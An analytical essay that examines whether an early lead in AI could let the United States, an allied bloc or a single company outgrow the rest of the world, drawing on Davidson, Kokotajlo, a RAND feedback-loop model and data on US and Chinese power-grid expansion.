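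The arithmetic is sound, since the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's also rose about eightfold, from 1:99 to 8:92. But that rise took four centuries and left Britain with less than a tenth of world output, so it gives little evidence about whether an economy that already produces a quarter of world output can multiply its ratio by eight while other countries react.

But the United States wouldn't need to repeat Britain's rise to produce more than half of the world's output. Its output would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's, which is about 1.6 doublings. This would take 19 months if US output doubled every year while the rest of the world's stayed constant, and longer if the first doubling took several years, as in Binder's simulation of the transition.

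A bloc would have a head start. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 percent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they produce 50.5 percent, just enough for a majority. South Korea and Taiwan, which he leaves out, would add a little, but the bloc would fall below half if Japan or a few large European countries stayed out.

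### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs to grow. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If the United States were cut off from both, it would have to rediscover much of what they know.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept this loss. If the United States produced more than half of world output and a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the United States would still produce more than half. It might also separate its economy gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. Or it could threaten a break to get a deal that avoided the loss. If output doubled every week, he says, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

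Recovering from a sudden separation takes longer if the leader's economy grows more slowly. An economy that doubles once a year needs 19 months to recover from a threefold fall, long enough for a rival to catch up in AI. The losses may also be unequal. If the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and falls to a third of its former size, while the others, who still have ASML and TSMC, lose only a third of theirs, the leader's share drops to about 43 percent. Gradual separation is more plausible, but it gives other countries time to notice and to build their own substitutes for whatever the leader supplies.

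### Would rivals copy their way level?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads between countries, because copying it is easier than discovering it. In the twentieth century, Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. The leader in AI would have to prevent similar catch-up, which Davidson thinks might be extremely hard.

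His recent example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. Davidson says the announcement itself made such systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance improved when the model used more computing to answer. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025. Davidson says DeepSeek copied American training techniques and improved on them.

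The lag was about four months. At one doubling a year, that amounts to a 26 percent lead, too little to make anyone dominant. But this is a single case from early 2025, and it shows only how long a rival took to match a product its maker had advertised. A company that kept its best model for its own use would give rivals less to work from. Software is also easier to copy than factories. As Kokotajlo points out, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

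Keeping AI secret would also mean giving up most of the money it could earn. When a company sells access to its model, customers abroad can collect the model's answers and train their own AI on them. Buyers can take apart chips, phones and robots to learn how they work. In a later discussion of the essay, Davidson said he expected technology to spread mostly through sales and publications, with spies and hackers accounting for only a small part. If he is right, even perfect security against spies and hackers would not stop most of the spread.

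Factories abroad may be the main way the leading country's gains from AI spread to other countries. The cognitive work an AI company sells is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, which are mostly in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then building more robots in Germany. If one American company controlled the AI, it might keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of it. In either case, the output would count toward Germany's GDP, and the German government could tax it.

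Washington could ban such sales, but every ban would cost American companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. The buyer's whole country also learns something from each sale about how to make the product. This reduces America's future share of world output, but neither buyer nor seller pays for that effect. A government that wanted dominance would have to block deals that made both sides richer, including deals with friendly democracies. Davidson thinks many Americans would find this unappealing.

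Davidson sees two ways it might still happen. The United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries had no access to advanced AI. Or a small group might seize power in a coup, use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade that helped rivals catch up. The first is much closer to current policy, and he considers it the most likely route.

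### The dispute over how fast copying would go

Kokotajlo argued in reply to Davidson's essay that diffusion would matter much less than Davidson feared. He had claimed in 2019 that even if progress sped up 10 to 100 times, leaks and successful spying would speed up only a little, because they would still depend on people and their institutions. In his reply, he applied the same argument to products. If one country invents at 100 times the normal speed while engineers elsewhere take the usual months or years to work out how a new machine works, the machine will be obsolete before they finish. In the formula, T falls a hundredfold while L hardly changes.

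He added that secrets would become easier to keep once AI did the research. Few people would know anything worth leaking, and foreign governments could not plant spies as employees in data centers that had no human staff.

Davidson objected that if AI does both the inventing and the copying, copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with clues such as a finished product. They turned out to be imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries had capable AI of their own or could buy it from the leader.

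When they compared the same case, Davidson conceded that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time, even with the help of weaker Chinese AI. But he expected that this burst of software progress would run out, and that others would then catch up in AI and could use it to build their own factories. Kokotajlo expected the two explosions to overlap, so that by then the leader would own more than half of the world's useful machinery.

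They agreed that the outcome depends on how quickly robots and factories could double soon after the burst. Davidson would accept Kokotajlo's conclusion if the leader could reach half of useful capital within about six months, but he wasn't sure that factories could double in under three months so early. The previous section's estimates of about a year support Davidson's doubt. At that speed, a six-month lead puts the leader 41 percent ahead. Kokotajlo's conclusion requires growth several times faster, or a leader that actively holds its rivals back.

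Kokotajlo expects the leader to hold its rivals back. He argued that a leader that knew a rival would catch up within six months would look for weapons or political schemes to delay it, and that superintelligent AI would probably find some. Davidson called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument, and thought that preventing others from developing such AI for years would be a massive advantage. This is no longer an argument about growth alone, however, since the leader would also be sabotaging its rivals.

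Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with enough of a head start, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He tried the example of Israel, six months ahead in AI with 5 percent of the world's computing power, but dropped it because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly. The example worked only if he assumed that the United States would still need six months to catch up. So the size of a lead depends partly on the size of the country that holds it.

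### Would one AI run an economy better than many firms?

Davidson's argument requires a leader that acts as a single unit, but the United States today has many competing companies. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gave a reason advanced AI might change that. Large companies have advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, because employees have their own aims, hide information and need supervision. At some size these costs outweigh the advantages. If copies of one AI did all the work and served the same person, most of these costs would disappear.

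Dai concluded that a country might put its whole economy under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused to. Such a country would also leak fewer secrets, because an AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe, a point from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that a commenter quoted on Dai's post.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted much of this but questioned whether it would carry over from companies to countries. He argued that inefficient countries usually survive, whereas inefficient firms go bankrupt, and that voters who dislike concentrated power may keep the laws that prevent it. Dai answered that countries also compete for military power, prestige and influence, and that a slower country would gradually lose its say in what happens. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform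 theirs, but admitted that the example was also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

The Soviet example weakens Dai's case. Planners failed partly because nobody could gather and use all the information that prices carry, and making workers loyal would not by itself solve that problem. An economy run by copies of one AI might also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Most importantly, countries with similar AI could all reorganize this way, so economies of scale would widen an existing lead but not create one. Dai's argument is more useful as a reply to the objection that technology would diffuse to other countries, because a leader organized this way could refuse trades that leak technology, which competing companies would make.

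### Who would be left behind next?

Davidson also objects that people might refuse to join a bloc that aims to outgrow everyone else, because they could foresee part of the bloc later doing the same to them. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

He suggests four reasons why it might not stop them. Members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as a belief in democracy, and not expect any smaller group to unite around one that excluded them. AI might let members make binding promises not to split again. Or the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop a breakaway. He finds the second and fourth most compelling.

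The fourth doesn't help a bloc of allies, the version he thinks most likely. By his figures, the United States produces about 49.5 percent of that bloc's output. If its lead in AI made it grow even slightly faster than its partners, its share would pass half, and it could then outgrow them as well. Its partners would have good reason to want guarantees before they helped shut anyone else out, and a shared belief in democracy might not reassure them enough.

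### Seizing resources in space

If technology reaches its limits, the leader stops growing and the others catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody owns, including the high seas, patents and especially the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country that collected the rest could control more than 99.9 percent of the solar system's resources, which would leave its rivals too little to catch up.

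It is unclear whether a country could take a larger share of space than its share of the world economy. If the United States produced 60 percent of world output, it might collect only 60 percent of the sun's energy, particularly if other countries saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. Expanding into space would then preserve its advantage without increasing it. Davidson thinks a country might get a larger share by moving first, or by convincing others that it would respect their sovereignty, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

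Space would matter late in the process. A billionfold increase in energy is about 30 doublings, so a country already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would need 30 more years if its energy use doubled every year. Expanding into space also fits poorly with Davidson's aim of a route to dominance that breaks no international norms, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, including by occupying it.

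### Could a single company do it?

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its own research, then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging its competitors. Because AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control almost all of the world's cognitive work. It would then have to acquire most of the world's physical capital before another company caught up.

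Davidson estimates the world's capital at $400 trillion, about four times world GDP. No company could buy that much, so a leading AI company would have to grow its own. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machinery and factories and had nine months to expand them. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else. If its capital doubled every year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fall short.

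The task would be easier if growth sped up along the way. Davidson and Hadshar considered the possibility that the growth rate would double after every three doublings of capital, in which case an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough. Davidson later decided that the period should be counted from the end of the burst of software progress, when the company's AI would be much better than at AGI. This made the scenario seem more plausible to him, but he still leaned against it. The $400 trillion target may also be too high, since it includes roads and office buildings, which cannot make robots.

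The AI company would need help from other firms, which could ask for a large share of the profits. Davidson's example is ASML, which might do better to wait six months and work with one of the AI company's competitors. Kokotajlo replied that the AI company could steal ASML's data, buy ASML or persuade its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted this because ASML keeps its secrets on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and its plants contain many years of its suppliers' output. A company with superintelligent AI might also be unusually good at persuading or tricking people, but neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo could say how good.

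A government would have strong reasons to intervene against a company gaining so much industrial power, and the company would have to resist with lobbying and lawsuits. But a company can decide for itself which trades to make, so it would leak less technology than a country of competing firms.

Davidson saw no obvious reason why a country would outgrow the world if no single company did. An American AI company would gain more from working with ASML and TSMC than with most American firms, and those foreign partners would grow along with it. For the United States to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to deliberately restrict trade.

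## When does an early lead widen, and when does it fade?

Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about whether rivals could copy technology as fast as a leader invented it. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a mathematical model in which the lead is affected by invention, copying, widespread use of AI, and investment of the income AI brings.

### Three gaps and what moves them

There are two blocs in the model, a leader and a follower, and each can be a single country. A bloc's output per person depends on its capital, its technology and its effective labor, meaning people plus AI workers. Sytsma follows three gaps between the blocs:

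- The technology gap, Δx, is the leader's advantage in how much each worker, human or AI, can produce.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is its advantage in effective labor, which comes from putting more AI to work.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is its advantage in the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person, Δy, is Δx + Δz. If investment responds slowly, 70 percent of that gap appears at once and the rest follows as the leader builds up its capital.

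Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, such as better laboratories or control over suppliers, and they fade after a set period. Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. If λ is negative, the gap closes by itself as the follower copies the leader. At λ = −0.14, a fourfold lead becomes a twofold one in about five years.

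The other four letters represent the links between the gaps. A leader that uses more AI improves its technology by learning from that use (β), but it can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run. Better technology makes AI worth using more widely (ρ). Scarce hardware limits deployment (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

| Symbol | What it measures | Values sampled | Basis for the range |
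|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses value; estimates for automated AI research |
| λz | Deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | Hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centers |
| β | Learning from use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | Better technology leading to wider use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
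| τ | Drag from scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | Chosen to cover mild and severe shortages |
| μ | Income paying for hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |

### Three ways for a lead to widen

The simplest way for a lead to widen is for the technology gap to reinforce itself, which happens when λx is positive. The leader's better AI then speeds up its research by more than copying helps the follower. If λx is 0.1, the gap doubles about every seven years. Because the gap is a logarithm, each doubling squares the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. In this model, any positive λx eventually produces a runaway lead, however fast the follower closes the other two gaps.

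A lead can also widen when λx is negative, through a loop between technology and deployment. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. It adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, which meanwhile shrinks at the rate λz, so the deployment gap settles where the two balance, at ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size adds β times as much to the technology gap every year. If this is more than the technology gap loses to copying, the lead widens. Rearranged, the condition is

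βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it can run, so the loop has to pass through investment. A technology gap raises income, income pays for hardware, and the extra hardware raises income again while also giving the leader more experience to learn from. Balancing these effects against the rates at which the technology and hardware gaps close gives

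βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A hardware shortage can hold a leader back, or it can protect the leader if it can buy enough hardware sooner than its rival.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four cases. Putting his numbers into the two conditions gives these results:

| Case | Deployment loop: βρ against λxλz | Hardware loop: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | The lead fades |
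| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | It fades only if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | The lead widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | The lead widens |

In the "scaling wall" case, AI stops improving quickly, learning from use is weak and every gap closes fast. In the "development flywheel" case, technology does not reinforce itself and AI workers are no more productive than people, but the lead still widens because the links between technology and use are so strong. Raising or lowering the main values by 20 percent almost never changed a case's outcome.

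In the stable gap case, the lead shrinks, but very slowly. All three λ are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, a technology gap of 1 would support a deployment gap of about 2.7, which would add 0.53 a year to the technology gap while copying removed 0.15. With scarce hardware, it supports a hardware gap of only 0.5, which adds 0.10 a year, less than copying removes. Solving the equations for this case gives the lead a half-life of about 32 years, longer than the 20 years that Sytsma simulates, so a leader could stay well ahead for a generation.

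Slow investment doesn't change whether a lead widens when hardware is plentiful, only how soon the technology gap shows up in income.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Because many of the values are unknown, Sytsma picked them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. At the largest advantage he allowed, a 24-month head start would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

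The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of the runs and widened in the rest, though often slowly. As a benchmark for severe cases, Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware with only a tenth of its own income.

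| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the lead faded. In the remaining runs, 16 to 38 percent depending on the row, the lead was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. In the model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead lasts, and the head start affects how far it has grown by year 20.

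Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the other 82. The development flywheel alone produced only two, because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI usually runs short of hardware. In an article about the report, Sytsma says the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took as little as three.

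### Why the shares are not probabilities

The results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew values evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so λx was positive in about 62 percent of draws, and a positive value always leads to a widening gap. Most of the divergence therefore came from his choice of range. He says the results describe how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and about 78 percent of these (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so (82) did. A reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that technology will feed itself in this way, and who accepts all of Sytsma's other ranges, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent instead of a half.

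Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimates suggest that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak for progress to sustain itself. Copying by rivals would further weaken the feedback's effect on the gap. So a 62 percent chance of a positive λx looks too high on present evidence, although the feedback is probably getting stronger.

The top of the range has another problem. Sytsma starts from recent progress in AI software, which has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumes that automated research would make the leader's progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of this gain improves technology across the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of that improvement after others copy it. This gives about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5.

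But this is a fixed amount that automated research would add to the gap each year, whereas λx multiplies the size of the gap. The two are equivalent only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. A fixed addition would belong in φ instead. If φ stayed at 0.53 and λx were −0.15, the technology gap would stop growing at about 3.5, when the leader would be some 34 times as advanced. The gap would start to close once the follower automated its own research.

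The evidence for the deployment loop is even weaker, because nobody has measured β or ρ. If each is sampled evenly between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25, while λxλz averages only about 0.03 when λx is negative. With plentiful hardware, the lead would therefore widen in most runs even without self-reinforcing technology, purely because of how the ranges were set.

The hardware equation, however, may understate the leader's advantage. In the stable-gap case, μ is a third of the size of λh, so a country eight times as rich as its rival would end up with only twice the hardware. In Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital, the same country would end up with eight times the capital. If hardware followed that rule, μ would be as large as λh, and any learning from use would make the lead widen. A poorer country might prevent this by spending a much larger share of its income on chips, which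 a low μ could represent. Whether the gap stays stable therefore depends on the share of income the follower spends on chips.

Other choices matter much less. Setting capital's share of income at 0.1 instead of 0.3 changes the fraction of runs with a decisive advantage by less than a percentage point, and lowering the benchmark from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap changes it by about one point.

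### Would copying keep the same strength?

In the model, the λ stay constant for 20 years, whatever the size of the gap. Sytsma points out that copying may speed up when the gap is large, because the follower has more to gain from it. If so, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would eventually level off. He expects the gap to be very large by then, but it could be smaller. For example, if λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for every 1 that the gap grows, the gap stops at 2, with the leader's technology about seven times as good. If λx falls by 0.1 instead, the gap stops at 1, with the leader's technology 2.7 times as good.

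AI models have been copied faster than even the fastest rate in Sytsma's range. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. At Sytsma's fastest rate, it would have fallen only to about 6.7 percent. But test scores exaggerate convergence when both sides approach the top of the scale, and these figures are from before AI did much of the research.

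Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also assumes fast copying. In this model, copying closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month, and the follower also gains from its own research. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. It still needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped making progress, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. So copying can bring the follower close quickly, but it needs strong research of its own to finish catching up.

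In Gan's scenario, improvements in AI also make research ten times as fast for the same computing power. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three months to cover the second. Copying could therefore keep the race close at first but be too slow to do so near the end. In RAND's model, a single constant, λx, represents both self-improvement and copying, so the balance between them cannot change during a run. Gan's figures come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are no better measured than Sytsma's.

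In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Sytsma models one of the forces behind copying. He argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors can afford it. But the cost falls for a fixed capability, and the leader may have developed better ones by then.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over the last two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries with less and less delay relative to rich ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used them grew. This growing gap in use accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. Sytsma's range for λz, which he based on the spread of smartphones, only allows deployment gaps to close by themselves. The historical record suggests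 that λz could be positive for poor followers, meaning that their deployment gaps would widen by themselves.

Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that AI will help countries catch up only if it makes learning and implementation easier where productive ability is weakest. If it mainly makes skilled workers more productive, access to the same models will not be enough. This obstacle matters less for a rival such as China, which already uses advanced technology on a large scale. A leader might therefore pull far ahead of most of the world and still have one or two competitors close behind.

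### If people still matter

The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can do, which Sytsma presents as a limiting case. He notes that economists more often treat technology as a complement to human labor. In an appendix he relaxes the assumption, using this formula for effective labor per person:

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε)

Here a is the number of AI workers per person, η is how much work each does compared with a human, and ε measures how easily they replace people, with ε = 1 meaning they are perfect substitutes. Sytsma finds that when ε is below 1, additional AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, which weakens the feedback. As AI takes over the work, this effect disappears and the original result returns. He concludes that imperfect substitution would probably change the timing of a decisive advantage without ruling it out.

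That conclusion holds for values of ε between 0 and 1, the only ones the appendix covers. If ε is negative, production requires both people and AI, so a shortage of people limits output. Take ε = −1, and suppose the follower has enough AI workers to match its human workforce (ηa = 1) while the leader has 100 times as many. Under the formula, the follower has 0.5 units of effective labor per person and the leader has 0.99, so a hundredfold advantage in AI workers would only about double effective labor. In this case the deployment and hardware loops would lose most of their effect, however quickly the leader built data centers.

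### Trade, other countries and politics

The model leaves out several other things, many of which Sytsma lists in another appendix. He treats all output as one good, so industries in which AI replaces people easily cannot grow at the expense of others. In the model, research advances smoothly, with no sudden breakthroughs. Savings rates are fixed, and nobody emigrates, although high incomes in the leading bloc might attract workers and widen the gap.

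In Sytsma's model, the blocs also do not trade. Sytsma writes that both might benefit if the leader sold AI-intensive goods to the follower, but that the follower might then have less reason to build its own industry. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) model trade among many countries and estimate that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still gain from cheaper imports, but they eventually have to adopt it themselves to stay competitive. These effects are small, and they come from AI well short of AGI. The results suggest that trade would make a follower richer than Sytsma's model implies, though not necessarily better able to compete.

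Sytsma acknowledges that the two-bloc model leaves out alliances and third countries. A third country might sell chips to both sides, license technology to the follower, or join the leader. In the main simulations, the follower also keeps the same policies even as it becomes a hundred times poorer, though Sytsma tests some late countermeasures separately. A real government would probably respond by raising taxes, rationing consumption or spending far more on hardware. Sytsma also notes that unemployment and retraining costs could limit how fast the leader deploys AI.

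His general reply is that a decisive advantage arises from several interacting feedback loops, so the finding does not depend on any single assumption. This is a good defense of the claim that such an advantage is possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely one is. That depends on how strong the loops are, and nobody knows the strength of the most important ones.

The leader in the simulations also never starts behind in any of the three gaps, but real rivals may each lead in something. Suppose, using the stable-gap values and plentiful hardware, that one country has 22 percent better technology while its rival has about 50 percent more effective labor from wider use of AI. Under Sytsma's equations, the gap then widens in the rival's favor, because the rival's experience improves its technology faster than the other country's better technology expands its use of AI. Sytsma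 draws a similar conclusion from the release of DeepSeek-R1. He argues that efficient models can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure, and that China's record of large-scale building and deployment could give it an advantage even without the best models.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States keeps a steady lead in output while AI mainly assists workers, but China gains ground once AI agents produce things independently. China's gains depend on rapid growth in the number and ability of its AI agents, which it could sustain only by adding enough chips and electricity to run them.

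## Who could build the power plants, data centers and factories fastest?

Widening an AI lead through investment requires chips to run the AI, electricity to run the chips and, later, factories and robots. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that once AGI exists in data centers, physical infrastructure becomes the main obstacle to its influence on the world. If he is right, rules about power lines and building permits affect the balance of power.

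### Waiting for a plug

An advanced AI chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore power between half a million and a million chips. Most data centers run day and night, so they need power even when solar and wind farms produce little or none.

A company that wants this much power must apply for a grid connection. Engineers study whether the existing lines and plants can handle the new load, and regulators decide who pays for upgrades. New power plants go through a similar study before they can sell electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) of proposed plants and batteries waiting for grid connections in the United States at the end of 2024, though developers never build most of what they propose.

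AI chips lose value while their owner waits for power. If a company has $30 billion of chips whose value halves every two years, a one-year delay costs it nearly $9 billion, so it will pay a great deal to get power sooner.

The worst American shortage is in the region of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having capacity available in future years, and the last two failed to secure enough.

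Federal regulators repeatedly objected to PJM's attempts to fix this in the autumn of 2026. PJM planned to start buying 6.8 GW of extra capacity on September 30, but put the purchase on hold at the last minute after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected, mainly to how PJM would divide the cost (Howland 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). PJM had also proposed that new data centers without matching new power plants should lose power first in an emergency. In October FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC did allow PJM to keep a registry of large users. PJM expects a shortfall from 2027. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM cannot now cut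 off data centers ahead of homes and hospitals on its own authority.

In November PJM asked for a more ambitious change, a single 12-month study covering new power plants and new large users together. PJM says in its filing that this would be twice as fast as the current process. But it expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first study would finish around the end of 2028. That is slow for the AI companies competing for the power, whose leads over one another are measured in months.

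The other grid operators are also rewriting their rules, because in June 2026 FERC ordered six of them to justify or change how they connect large users. One commissioner warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if they failed, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). The orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

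Most of the grid operators that answered offer a faster connection to customers who agree to use less power when the grid is strained. The law firm Holland & Knight summarizes the terms in *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). In PJM's version, a customer must be able to cut its use within five minutes. It loses the service for 120 days after one failure and for good after a second. SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, offers a temporary connection for up to seven years and proposes a service that cuts customers' power to zero whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring their own new power supply.

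Flexible connections could let the United States run many more chips without waiting for new power plants, since grids have spare capacity except at peak times. They work better for training models than for services that customers use all day. They would work poorly for a factory whose machines could not stop at five minutes' notice.

### What Washington can speed up

One of the three parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is about infrastructure. The plan argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, and that American dominance in AI depends on reversing this trend.

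An executive order from the same month covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, and the power lines, chip factories and power plants that go with them. It directs agencies to exempt such projects from lengthy environmental reviews where the law allows, and to offer federal land. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

These measures remove federal obstacles, but state and local governments control many others. Most data centers stand on private land, where local governments control zoning. States decide which customers lose power first and how much households pay. Building quickly will also sometimes conflict with keeping electricity bills down. The Energy Department asked for changes to PJM's emergency purchase to make sure that data centers, not households, would pay for it. It cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary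 promise by companies to shield consumers from these costs.

The order also favors power plants that can run at any hour, such as gas, coal and nuclear. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, an analysis for the Environmental Defense Fund, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) name the limited supply of gas turbines as an obstacle to new projects. They also found that developers canceled 13.1 GW of planned clean power in 2025, more than in earlier years, and 1.5 GW of planned fossil power. But developers had started that year with more than five times as much clean power planned as fossil power.

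### The two countries side by side

China adds far more generating capacity than the United States. It had 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is an increase of about 409 GW. The United States added 62.3 GW of renewable energy and large batteries in the year to September 2026, more than 20 times its net increase in fossil and nuclear power, according to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*. Together, these U.S. additions total about 65 GW.

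| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Net new power capacity, latest year | about 65 GW, including batteries | about 409 GW |
| Growth in electricity use, 2026 | about 1% (first half) | 3.7% (January to October) |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 |
| Share of world manufacturing | about 17% | about 28% |

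For power that is available around the clock, China's advantage is larger than the sixfold difference in total new capacity. About 186 GW of China's increase was solar and 118 GW was wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt than nuclear or gas plants. The remaining 100 GW or so was mostly coal, gas, hydropower and nuclear. The comparable American increase was probably only a few gigawatts, because retiring coal plants offset most of the new gas plants.

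However, China's building has slowed. It added about 124 GW of solar in the first ten months of 2026, a slower pace than the previous year's, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The average Chinese power plant also ran for 214 fewer hours in those months than in the same period of 2025. The growing share of solar panels, which are idle at night, explains part of this drop, but a drop is also what one would expect if China were building capacity faster than it can use it.

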